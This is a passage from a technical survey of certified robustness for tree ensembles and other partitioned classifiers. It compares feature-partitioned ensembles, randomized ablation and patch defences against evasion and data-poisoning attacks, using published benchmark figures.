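Giving each tree its own features lowered accuracy by at most three points. It clearly helped under attack on the digits, where even the most favourable estimate for the ordinary ensemble at k = 3 is 0.65. On the clothing images it made almost no difference at k = 3. On the web-spam data the solver timed out on more than 90% of inputs, so there is no useful figure for comparison. For ensembles of equal size, the new algorithm checked 500 web-spam inputs in 2 seconds, while the solver took 902 seconds.

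Calzavara and colleagues state that verifying these boosted ensembles remains NP-hard for k-feature attacks. This seems to conflict with their own algorithm, which appears to run in polynomial time. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and k, and k never needs to exceed the number of features. The hardness claim is more plausible for attacks measured by the sum of the changes, where the budget need not be a small whole number.

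Giving each tree separate features guarantees less robustness in a boosted ensemble than in a majority vote. Changing one feature still affects only one tree, but that tree may contribute more to the total than all the others combined. The developer therefore can't tell from the number of trees how many changed features the ensemble will withstand, and has to run the calculation for each input.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

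Sometimes the developer knows which features an attacker can change, or which ones should not affect the decision. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) calls an ensemble sensitive to a set of features S if two inputs that differ only in S can receive clearly different scores. One motivation is fairness, where S might contain race or gender. Unlike a certificate for a single input, this property concerns every possible input.

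Earlier tools looked for one such pair of inputs, while Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, measures how widespread the problem is. The thresholds in an ensemble divide the input space into finitely many regions, and the score is constant within each. XCount estimates how many regions can be paired with another that differs only in S but has a score that differs by more than a chosen gap. It splits the counting into smaller parts and corrects for regions counted in more than one part. The estimate's error stays within guaranteed limits at a chosen level of confidence.

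XCount was reportedly about ten times faster than the alternatives on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The experiments also confirmed that regularisation reduces the number of sensitive regions. That number doesn't measure the share of real inputs that are sensitive, because it counts every region equally, whether it contains many real inputs or none.

XCount can also limit the distance between the two inputs, but its formal definition of distance counts the thresholds crossed, not the features altered. If the thresholds for the number of links are 3 and 5, reducing the links from 7 to 0 crosses two thresholds but alters one feature. A limit of one threshold would therefore miss some one-feature attacks. To cover every change to S, the limit must be at least the number of thresholds on the features in S.

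A partitioned forest limits sensitivity by construction. Changing the features in S can flip at most r|S| trees, and each flip changes the vote total by 2, so the total can change by at most 2r|S|. With 33 rounds and one chosen feature, that is at most 66 on a scale from −297 to +297. This bound holds for every input, but a change of 66 can still reverse a close vote.

### An exact certificate for an intrusion detector

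Exact verification of ordinary forests can work in practice when the attacker's changes are small. Zaro (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted ensemble of 300 trees to recognise attacks in network traffic, in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Each record describes one connection by 82 features. The simulated attacker could change 42 of them, such as the sizes and timing of its own packets, but not those that describe the server's responses.

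Following Kantchelian and colleagues, Zaro used integer programming to search for any permitted change that would hide an attack. At the smaller of two budgets, the attacker could roughly double a typical feature. The certificates covered at least 99.8% of the tested attack records for the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for the boosted ensemble. At the larger budget, the attacker could increase a typical feature about fivefold, and the certificates covered at least 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for the boosted ensemble. The solver left 49 cases undecided across all runs.

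These certificates assume that every change is limited in size, so they do not cover k-feature attacks, in which an attacker could report any duration for a connection. They also assume that 40 features stay fixed. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely heavily on those features, though he did not test this explanation. If so, the results depend on features the attacker can't change and are weak evidence of how well the ensemble withstands a falsified feature.

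The certificates also don't cover new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested the models on that family, the random forest detected 76.2% of those attacks on average and the boosted ensemble detected 40.2%.

Kantchelian and colleagues' program can also handle k-feature attacks on such forests, but it may be much harder to solve for them. When changes are small, many tests can't change their result, so the solver can ignore them. If the attacker can change any k features by any amount, the solver has to consider every test in the forest.

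## Guarantees that also cover tampered training data

So far, the attacker has acted only after the forest was trained. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also make the trees learn something false, which is called poisoning. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with evasion. The attacker changes the training data so that the model learns to react to a signal, called a trigger, and later puts the trigger into an input.

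Giving each member separate features also limits the damage from tampered training data. In feature partition aggregation, Hammoudeh and Lowd train each member on every training row and label, but only on the columns in its own block. The member uses only those columns when it votes, too, so an attacker who alters one feature in every training row and in the input can affect only one member.

### One compromised sensor

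Suppose five sensors monitor a machine, and each of an ensemble's five members reads a different sensor. The training data consist of 10,000 records that technicians labelled "normal" or "fault". An attacker controls sensor 3 and often makes it report 99 while the machine is running normally, so member 3 learns that 99 means "normal". Later the machine develops a fault, the attacker makes sensor 3 report 99 again, and member 3 votes "normal".

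The other four members never read sensor 3. The attack doesn't change their training data or their inputs, so they learn the same rules and cast the same votes. If all five members would have voted "fault", the attack changes the vote to 4 to 1.

An ordinary evasion certificate doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nobody tampered with the training data. Guarantees that cover only a limited number of tampered rows don't help either, since the attacker can tamper with all 10,000. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that such defences typically withstand tampering with less than 1% of the rows.

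### What the certificate states

Let X be the table of training features, with one column per feature, and let x be the input. The attacker turns them into X′ and x′ but leaves the labels alone. Write X ⊖ X′ for the set of columns in which the two tables differ, and x ⊖ x′ for the set of features in which the two inputs differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd call their guarantee certified feature robustness. For a radius of k it states:

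if |(X ⊖ X′) ∪ (x ⊖ x′)| ≤ k, then f′(x′) = f(x),

where f is the ensemble trained on X and f′ is the ensemble trained on X′. Their definition has the correct label in place of f(x), so it applies to inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly.

A column counts once, whether the attacker alters one value in it or all 10,000. A feature altered in both the training data and the input also counts once, because the formula takes the union of the two sets. The attack on sensor 3 therefore has size 1. If the attacker tampered with sensor 3 during training and sensor 4 during the fault, the size would be 2.

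The radius is computed from the vote margin, so a unanimous vote of five members has a radius of 2. The operator may have only the tainted data and see a vote of 4 to 1, which has a radius of 1. This radius is still useful because the definition treats the clean and tainted datasets alike. If the attacker controlled at most one sensor, restoring the clean data would change at most one feature, so the operator can conclude that the ensemble would have predicted "fault" without the attack.

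### When the proof holds

Every member trains on all the labels, so the guarantee holds only if the labels are clean. They can be corrupted even if nobody edits the label column. For example, if software labels a record "fault" whenever sensor 3 exceeds some value, whoever controls sensor 3 also controls the labels.

The developer must also fix the blocks without looking at data that an attacker can alter. Suppose a program ranks the features by their importance in the training data and distributes them so that each member gets some important ones. Altering one column can change the ranking and move other columns to different members. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest choosing a partitioning strategy on validation data, which they say need not be clean. Such data may be good enough for achieving accuracy, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes can't influence the choice.

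The partitioned forest of Calzavara and colleagues, designed to resist evasion attacks, violates this condition because of its acceptance test. If one altered column makes a round fail the test, the algorithm draws a new split and trains entirely different trees. A developer can avoid this by dropping the test and fixing all the splits in advance. Each altered feature then affects at most one tree per round, in both training and prediction.

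Finally, training must be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same member. Otherwise a member might vote differently after retraining even though no attacker changed its columns. In their work on poisoned rows, Levine and Feizi sort each member's records and fix the random seed before training. They give each member a different seed to make the members' outputs less correlated.

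### Splitting rows instead of columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their method as the transpose of Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation, which divides the rows of the training data, rather than the columns, among the members. Both methods use the same formula for the radius, but they protect against different changes.

| | Separate columns | Separate rows |
|---|---|---|
| Each member trains on | all rows, some columns | some rows, all columns |
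| The radius counts | altered features | inserted or deleted rows |
| One feature altered in every row | reaches one member | can reach every member |
| One row inserted | can reach every member | reaches one member |
| One label flipped | can reach every member | counts as two changes |
| Altered input | covered | not covered |

A flipped label counts as two changes because Levine and Feizi treat any changed row as one deletion and one insertion. The new row may go to a different member, since they assign each row by its content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of members and use the remainder to choose the member. Assigning rows in order would be unsafe, because an attacker who inserted one row at the top could move every later row to a different member.

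Scaling the data also works differently in the two designs. When each member has its own columns, the developer can divide a column by its average over all rows, because only one member uses that column. If the members have separate rows instead, a single tampered row could change that average and so affect every member. Levine and Feizi found this error in the training code they had adopted and corrected it by computing the scaling constants separately for each share of the rows.

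Row splitting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail with clean training data, which *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes. The certificate then shows that poisoning a few rows can't make the trigger succeed. But if the ensemble would misclassify the altered input even without poisoning, the certificate shows only that poisoning a few rows can't change the wrong prediction.

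On the MNIST digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 members to certify half of the test images against 509 inserted or deleted rows, out of 60,000. With members trained on separate columns, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of CIFAR10 predictions against 25 altered pixels, which must be in the same positions in every image. This could amount to 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images, but the guarantee does not cover even one inserted image.

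### Attackers who flip labels

Hammoudeh and Lowd extend their definition to attacks that alter features and flip training labels in any combination totaling at most k. Their appendix gives two ways to train the ensemble so that each label affects only one member, and neither changes the formula for the radius.

The simpler way is to split the rows as well as the columns. With 11 members, each then trains on about an eleventh of the columns in about an eleventh of the rows, or less than 1% of the table. Together they use only about 9% of it.

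The alternative is to split only the labels. Each member trains on its columns for every row but uses the labels only for its own share of rows, treating the rest as unlabelled. This wastes less data without weakening the proof, since an attacker who alters a feature in one row may already alter it in all of them. The members then need semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

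Levine and Feizi had already used label splitting against attackers who can change only labels. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The median is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Members | Accuracy, rows split | Median row changes | Accuracy, only labels split | Median label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
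| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

When the rows are split, adding members raises the highest possible radius but leaves each member with too few images to learn from. Levine and Feizi avoided most of this loss by splitting only the labels. They could assume that the images were clean, so they trained one shared network on all of them to extract features, and each member learned only a simple classifier on top. A shared network would break Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee, because one altered pixel could affect every member through it. Each member would have to learn from its own columns alone, so the loss of accuracy would probably be greater. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open which of their two versions gives larger radii.

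These radii also assume that one flipped label is enough to change a member's vote, an assumption that Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop in EnsembleCert.

Both versions need a correction to how they assign data to members. Hammoudeh and Lowd assign each row, or its label, using a function of the row's features and label. Taken literally, this lets an attacker who alters one feature in every row send all the rows to different members, which could change every vote. The general condition, from a theorem in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that an item's assignment may depend on trusted data and on the item itself, but not on any other item the attacker can alter. Assigning rows by a fixed row number satisfies this condition, because the attacker in this setting can't insert, delete or reorder rows.

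### Run-off voting

With three or more classes, the vote margin ignores members that voted for neither of the top two. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, make use of these members by holding two rounds of voting:

1. Each member votes for its favourite class, and the two classes with the most votes go through.
2. Each member votes for whichever of these two classes it scores higher.

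The members must therefore give every class a score. A neural network already does this, and a decision tree can use each class's share of the training records in a leaf. The method requires no retraining, and with two classes it gives the same result as an ordinary vote.

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the benefit with four members and classes 0, 1 and 2. Two members vote for class 0, one for class 1 and one for class 2. Ties go to the lower-numbered class. In an ordinary vote the radius is 0, because moving one vote from class 0 to class 1 makes class 1 win 2 to 1.

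The run-off raises the radius to 1, because the members that voted for classes 1 and 2 both rank class 0 second. If the attacker again moves one vote from class 0 to class 1, class 0 ties with class 2 for second place and advances on the tie rule. In the second round, the member that voted for class 2 votes for class 0, and class 0 wins the resulting 2 to 2 tie.

An attacker can defeat the winner c in two ways. One is to get a rival y into the second round and make it beat c there. Let s be the other class that originally reached the second round. Define g(a, b) as the votes for a minus the votes for b in the first round, less 1 if b would win a tie. Let h(a, b) be the same quantity when every member chooses between a and b. The winner is safe from this attack for up to

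min over y of max{⌊g(s, y)/2⌋, ⌊h(c, y)/2⌋}

altered features. The formula takes the larger of the two numbers because y has to overtake s in the first round and also beat c in the second. If y is s itself, it is already in the second round, and the first number is 0.

The other way is to knock c out in the first round, for which two rivals must both overtake it. Let i and j be the values of g for c against these rivals. Moving a vote from c to one rival reduces that gap by 2 and the other by 1. The number of altered features that c can withstand is therefore

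d(i, j) = 1 + min{d(i − 2, j − 1), d(i − 1, j − 2)}.

The recursion stops with d(i, j) = 0 when the larger gap is at most 1, except when both gaps equal 1. There, d(1, 1) = 1 because the attacker can push only one rival past c with a single vote. The certificate uses the pair of rivals with the smallest d, and the final radius is the smaller of the results for the two kinds of attack. In the four-member example, both results are 1.

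A lemma in Hammoudeh and Lowd's appendix misprints the stopping rule, using the smaller gap where it should use the larger. The misprinted rule is safe but needlessly pessimistic. For gaps of 5 and 0, it gives 0, although an attacker must move three votes to close the larger gap. The rule in the main text and the original formula of Rezaei and colleagues both give the correct value of 2.

Rezaei and colleagues tested run-off voting on ensembles whose members were trained on separate rows. It raised certified accuracy over an ordinary vote by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and 3.1 on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains for large attacks. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly, because the second round also counts members that are poor at classifying the input.

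The run-off also takes less time to train than the overlapping shares of Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shares, training took about 3 hours for the run-off ensemble and 47.3 hours for an overlapping ensemble with 16 times as many members. The run-off ensemble still had higher certified accuracy against large attacks.

A developer who has the compute for more training can instead train several copies of each member with different seeds and average their scores. The copies share the same data, so they count as one member and the proof doesn't change. With 50 shares, 16 copies per share and a run-off, Rezaei and colleagues certified 27.5% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for overlapping shares without a run-off. The same method should work for trees with separate features.

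### Graphs, random noise and generated text

Gosch and colleagues apply partitioning to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph partly by their links to other nodes. Simple partitioning fails because labels and links are scarce. On the Cora-ML dataset, with 40% of the nodes used for training, splitting the labels among 281 members gives each about four labels for seven classes. Even with 80 members, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network. Splitting the links among more than 50 members leaves each with almost none.

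Gosch and colleagues have each member predict extra labels and links from its own share before training. These predictions use no other member's labels or links, so an altered label or link still affects only one member. This gave consistently stronger guarantees on several datasets and might also help feature-partitioned members that see few labels. However, the method assumes that the node features are clean, because every member uses them and they determine which member gets each label or link.

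Instead of using fixed shares, the method in Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) draws random samples of the training rows, adds noise to the features, labels and input, and averages the predictions. The certificate sets separate limits on the number of tampered rows, the change to each row's features, the change to its label and the change to the input. It can therefore cover small changes to every feature of an input, which separate columns can't. But it relies on few rows being tampered with or on the changes being small, so it would probably guarantee little against an attacker who falsifies one sensor's readings at will in every row. An earlier noise-based method by Weber and colleagues also covered training data and input together, but Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that its guarantee on CIFAR10 amounts to at most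 three altered pixels across the whole dataset.

Most of the scores above are computed as if the attacker could prepare a different tampered dataset for each test input, as Levine and Feizi point out, but a real attacker usually has to commit to one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore gives a collective certificate for ensembles whose members train on separate shares of the data. It bounds the fraction of a set of test inputs that stay correct when a single attack with a fixed budget is used against all of them. The paper applies this to text by treating the choice of each next token, a word or part of a word, as a classification with many classes.

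## Comparison with random masking and patch defences

Random masking, also called randomized ablation, limits an attacker's influence without dividing the features in advance. One model votes many times on the same input, each time using only a small random selection of the features. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the method and proved a certificate for it. Hammoudeh and Lowd regard it as the leading earlier defence against k-feature attacks and mainly compare their own partitioned ensembles with it.

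### One model, many masked copies

Randomized ablation makes copies of the input. Each copy keeps e of the d features, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The model classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes wins. With the six-feature spam filter and e = 2, there are 15 possible copies, one for each pair of features, such as links and account age.

The model must be able to distinguish a masked feature from a real value. For grey images, Levine and Feizi store each brightness s between 0 and 1 as the pair (s, 1 − s). Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and a masked pixel is (0, 0), which never encodes a real brightness. In concurrent work, Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with random values, so their model couldn't distinguish them from genuine pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median certified radius was 16 pixels with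 masking and one colour channel of a single pixel with random values.

To compute the attacker's reach, suppose k features change. A copy is affected only if it keeps at least one of them. There are C(d, e) possible copies, and C(d − k, e) of them keep none of the altered features. Those copies look the same before and after the attack, so the model gives them the same votes. The attacker can therefore reach at most this share of the copies:

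Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e).

In the spam filter, changing one feature can affect 1 − 10/15, or a third, of the copies. With the six features split into three blocks of two, it can also affect one member in three.

The vote condition also takes the same form as before. An attack can lower the winner's share p_W by at most Δ and raise the runner-up's share p_R by at most Δ, so the prediction can't change if

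p_W − p_R > 2Δ.

This is the margin condition W − R > 2a divided by the number of votes.

### Masked copies reach less far

A fair comparison of the two counts should have each vote use the same number of features. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The table compares masked copies that each keep 25 pixels to a partition into 31 blocks of about 25 pixels.

| Altered pixels | Share of masked copies reached | Share of partition members reached |
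|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 48.4% |
| 20 | 48.1% | 64.5% |

Masking does better because one copy often contains several altered pixels, which together can change only one vote. With disjoint blocks, an attacker who knows the blocks can alter each pixel in a different block, so each can change a separate vote. With masking, the choice of pixels doesn't matter, because every selection of 25 pixels is equally likely and any ten altered pixels therefore affect the same share of copies.

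The formula for Δ also gives the average reach in a forest whose trees share features. In a finite forest, some choices of features reach more trees than average unless the subsets happen to balance perfectly. Voting over every possible subset removes this variation, so the worst choice of features reaches no more trees than the average one.

A unanimous vote would give a radius of 21 pixels with masked copies and 15 with the 31 blocks, so counting alone favours masking. If partitioned ensembles achieve larger radii in practice, their members must vote more accurately. This is plausible, because each member always receives the same pixels and can specialise in them, while the masked model has to handle any selection.

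### Estimating the vote

Random masking produces too many votes to count in full. Levine and Feizi obtained their largest radii on MNIST by keeping 45 of the 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways. They therefore draw 1,000 randomly masked copies to identify the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. If 8,000 of those 10,000 votes go to the likely winner, its true share is above 79.3% with 95% confidence.

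The certificate then holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty, because the sample may overstate the winner's share. Over many inputs, up to 5% could receive an invalid certificate. A developer can reduce this risk with little loss of radius by using more copies and requiring higher confidence, but this takes more computing time. When Levine and Feizi used about 100,000 copies and required 99.9% confidence, their median radii on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

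Sampling makes the margin condition harder to use when there are many classes, because the developer has to bound the shares of all the classes at once. Levine and Feizi also prove a certificate based on that condition, but their experiments use a stricter rule that needs only the winner's share, p_W > 0.5 + Δ. Suppose the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%. The stricter rule allows any Δ below 10%, while the margin condition allows any Δ below 27.5%. With 25 kept pixels, the certified radius is 3 under the stricter rule and 9 under the margin condition.

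Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, use the margin condition and prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the model. Every true share is a multiple of 1/C(d, e), so they also tighten their estimated bounds by rounding them to the nearest multiple that is still safe. For 25 of 784 pixels, these multiples are about 10⁻⁴⁷ apart, so the rounding can't matter much. The comparison with the runner-up probably matters more. With 25 kept pixels, Levine and Feizi report a median radius of 5 on MNIST, while Hammoudeh and Lowd obtained 10 at the same setting using Jia and colleagues' version.

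Even a tight certificate can cover far fewer changes than known attacks need. Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST model with an existing search method, which had to alter a median of 31 pixels to succeed, whereas the median certified radius was 8 pixels.

The developer can avoid sampling by choosing a small, fixed set of copies. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) derives such a method as a special case of a more general one. Each feature is visible in 1/α of the copies, so k altered features are visible in at most k/α of them. For α = 31 and ten altered pixels, the bound is 32%, the same as for the partition.

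With only α copies, each feature is visible in just one, so the visible features form disjoint blocks, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's design. The remaining difference is that this variant uses one model for all the blocks instead of a separate model for each. Levine and Feizi report that it performs somewhat worse than random masking, although it runs much faster and its guarantees hold with certainty. Disjoint blocks alone therefore don't seem to explain why Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles beat random masking. The separately trained members and the choice of blocks are more likely reasons.

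### Four datasets

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two defences on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3 °C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15%. They tuned the number of members and the number of kept features on validation data. The table shows the median certified radius, which is the largest number of altered features for which at least half of the test predictions are both correct and certified.

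| Dataset | Features | Partition, ordinary vote | Partition, run-off | Masking, Levine and Feizi | Masking, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | same | 0 | 1 |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | same | 1 | 1 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd emphasise the results with run-off voting, where the partition leads 13 pixels to 10 and 12 to 10 on the two image datasets. With an ordinary vote, it leads by one pixel on CIFAR-10 and trails by one on MNIST. They did not use a run-off with the masked model, although it also scores every class and might benefit from one. Much of the partition's lead on images may therefore come from the voting rule.

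The best partitioned ensembles used fewer pixels per vote than the best random masking. On CIFAR-10, they had 115 members with about nine pixels each, while the masked copies kept 15. On MNIST, each member used 13 pixels and each masked copy kept 25. The members' pixels lay in a regular pattern across the image, whereas a random selection can leave large areas unseen. Because each member sees fewer pixels, 13 altered CIFAR-10 pixels reach 11% of the members, while ten altered pixels reach 14% of the masked copies.

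A larger radius usually means lower accuracy, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared the two methods at equal radii. This table gives the radius in brackets after each value.

| Dataset | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, partition at the same radius | Accuracy, partition at its largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7% (10) | 75.0% (10) | 62.4% (13) |
| MNIST | 93.1% (10) | 96.1% (10) | 87.2% (12) |
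| Weather | 75.2% (1) | 85.3% (1) | 76.1% (4) |
| Ames | 67.2% (1) | 84.6% (1) | 65.5% (3) |

At the same radius, the partition was more accurate than masking on every dataset, by 3 to 17 percentage points. At its largest radius, it lost that advantage on every dataset except Weather. On MNIST, increasing the radius by the last two pixels reduced the partition's accuracy by about nine points, leaving it six points below masking.

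The two defences used different kinds of model on the tabular data, where the results look the most one-sided. Hammoudeh and Lowd used boosted trees for the partition but linear models for masking, because training with masks requires repeatedly showing the model a new random selection of features, which suits neural networks and linear models but generally not trees. The partition still had a larger median radius and higher accuracy when they restricted it to linear members as well, so the trees can't account for the whole gap.

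The settings suggest another cause. On the Weather data, the best masked copies kept 45 of the 128 features. Altering two features then affects 58% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified for k = 2, and the median radius of 1 is the highest possible with this setting. The partition had 21 members with about six features each, so altering four features affects only 19% of them. A linear model gives each feature one fixed weight regardless of which others are masked, so it probably performs poorly when most features are missing, whereas a linear member of a partition can learn weights that suit its own few features.

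Speed is the clearest difference. For each prediction, the masked model classified up to 100,000 masked copies of the input, while the partition ran each of its members once. Certifying an MNIST digit took 0.68 seconds with masking and 2.9 milliseconds with the partition, so the partition was 235 times faster there, and it was 3,134 times faster on the Weather data. Masking could narrow this gap by using fewer copies, since Levine and Feizi got the same medians with about a tenth as many. Even then, the partition would be more than 20 times faster on every dataset.

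On images, however, the partition takes longer to train than the masked model because it needs many networks instead of one. With 25 members, training took twice as long on CIFAR-10 and four times as long on MNIST. At the ensemble sizes that gave the largest radii, it took about ten times as long on both, although a developer with enough machines can train all the members at once. On tabular data, boosted trees trained so quickly that the partition was 18 times faster to train than the masked model on Weather and 60 times faster on Ames.

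Unlike the partition, random masking protects only against altered inputs. Its votes all come from one trained model, so altering a single column of the training data could change every vote.

### What a known shape is worth

In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels at will, but only inside one small region, such as a sticker on a road sign. Any certificate for 25 altered pixels also covers a 5 × 5 patch. But it covers far more than is needed to defend against a patch, because only 784 of the roughly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image form a 5 × 5 square.

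*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the fact that a patch covers adjacent pixels, and keeps pixels that lie together. In its example, a 3 × 3 patch covers part of an 8 × 8 image, and each masked copy of the image keeps four pixels. If the four are chosen independently, 46% of the copies include part of the patch. If they form a 2 × 2 block, only 25% do, because a block that overlaps the patch tends to contain several patch pixels.

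Keeping a vertical band of pixels works better still. If bands that run off one edge continue at the other, an image w pixels wide has w possible bands of width s. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of them. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches eight of the 32 bands of width 4, or 25%. Each of these bands contains 128 pixels. If each copy instead kept 128 pixels chosen at random, 97% of the copies would include at least one of the patch's 25 pixels.

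With so few bands, the model can classify all of them, so the certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty. The certificate is the usual margin condition with a = m + s − 1. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against a 5 × 5 patch and classified 83.8% correctly without an attack. An earlier patch defence had certified 30.3%.

The gain disappears if the patch has an unexpected shape. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches at least 24 of the 32 bands, whatever their width. Those bands cast three quarters of the votes, so no certificate is possible. The same strip turned upright touches only four bands of width 4. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by testing all eight rectangles with 24 pixels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

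| Defence | Worst 24-pixel rectangle | Best 24-pixel rectangle | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition with run-off, 180 members | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Random masking, Jia and colleagues | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Vertical bands | 0 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |

The first two rows don't vary between rectangles because those certificates cover any 24 pixels, including scattered ones and several patches at once.

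*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduces BagCert, a single network whose many votes each depend on a small window of the image. BagCert is less sensitive to the patch's shape than vertical bands are. If each window were 5 × 5 pixels, for example, a 4 × 6 patch away from the edges would touch 80 windows, and a 1 × 24 strip would touch 140. A thin strip still affects more votes than a compact patch of the same area, but it no longer reaches most of them. Because the network produces all its votes in one run, it certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds.

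Metzen and Yatsura also sharpen the vote count. The ordinary condition assumes that every vote the patch can reach currently supports the winner, whereas they check the actual votes at each possible patch position. If R is the set of votes that a patch at one position can reach, the prediction is safe from that patch when the winner's lead among the votes outside R is larger than |R|, because in the worst case every vote in R goes to the rival and each closes the gap by one. This typically certified about 3 percentage points more images with the same model. It works for the same reason as counting trees separately for each input, since changing a vote that already goes to the rival cannot reduce the winner's lead.

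Even at its worst, BagCert beats the partition against a single rectangular patch, though only by 1.5 points. The partition is the better choice when the attacker can use several patches or scattered pixels, or may also have tampered with the training images.

Some patch defences also depend on the size of the patch. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that PatchGuard, another defence based on small windows, is tuned to one patch size and guarantees nothing against a slightly larger patch. Band smoothing has improved since the 2020 results. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), combining it with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, made certificates stronger and reduced the computation they required, without a large loss of accuracy.

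### Gaussian noise and newer certificates

The best-known form of randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every feature instead of masking most of them. Its certificate covers any change up to a certain Euclidean length, including small changes to all features at once. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for a majority vote, with noise on both the inputs and the network's weights. Such a guarantee gives weak protection when converted to cover k-feature attacks. Changing k grey pixels from black to white has a Euclidean length of √k, so certifying nine pixels takes a radius of 3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a feature has no upper limit, like the reading of a compromised sensor, no finite radius is enough. Jia and colleagues tested the conversion on ImageNet with five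 altered pixels, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top three. Masking certified 69.2% of the images, and the converted Gaussian certificate covered 9.0%.

Since Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2023 comparison, newer work has made it possible to verify some ordinary networks, which neither mask nor divide their features, against changes to a few pixels. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST digit, too many to check one by one, so *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks them in groups. Its verifier might, for example, fix two pixels that the attacker alters and leave the other three open. If bounds on the network's output prove this case safe, the verifier doesn't need to check any other set of five that contains those two pixels. Otherwise it fixes a third pixel and tries again. It calls an integer-programming solver only when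 all five are fixed and the bounds still fail.

With a budget of five pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier verifier. These percentages exclude images that were not candidates, so they are not certified accuracies and can't be compared with the figures for partitions. The running times are easier to compare. Deng and colleagues' verifier took 75 seconds on average for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones, while a partitioned ensemble certifies a digit in about 3 milliseconds. Although the verifier is slower, it lets the developer keep an existing network and its full accuracy.

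*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) extends masking to explaining predictions. It uses the votes on random feature subsets to work out how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and proves that an attacker can't freely manipulate the resulting explanation. Neither EnsembleSHAP nor FocusBranch provides a new comparison of partitioning and masking, so the ranking of those two still rests on the 2023 experiments.

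## What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes than ordinary ones on inputs that have not been attacked. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) note this in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* for trees trained to withstand small changes to every feature. Partitioned ensembles lose accuracy for a different reason, since each member must predict from a small share of the features.

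### Smaller blocks

For comparison, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained one undefended model on all of each dataset's features. The table gives its accuracy in percent, followed by the accuracy of partitioned ensembles with an ordinary vote. The median certified radius is in brackets.

| Dataset | One model, all features | 5 blocks | 25 blocks | 50 to 55 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 91.5 (2) | 78.7 (8) | 70.4 (10) |
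| MNIST | 99.6 | 99.5 (2) | 95.8 (9) | 84.5 (8) |
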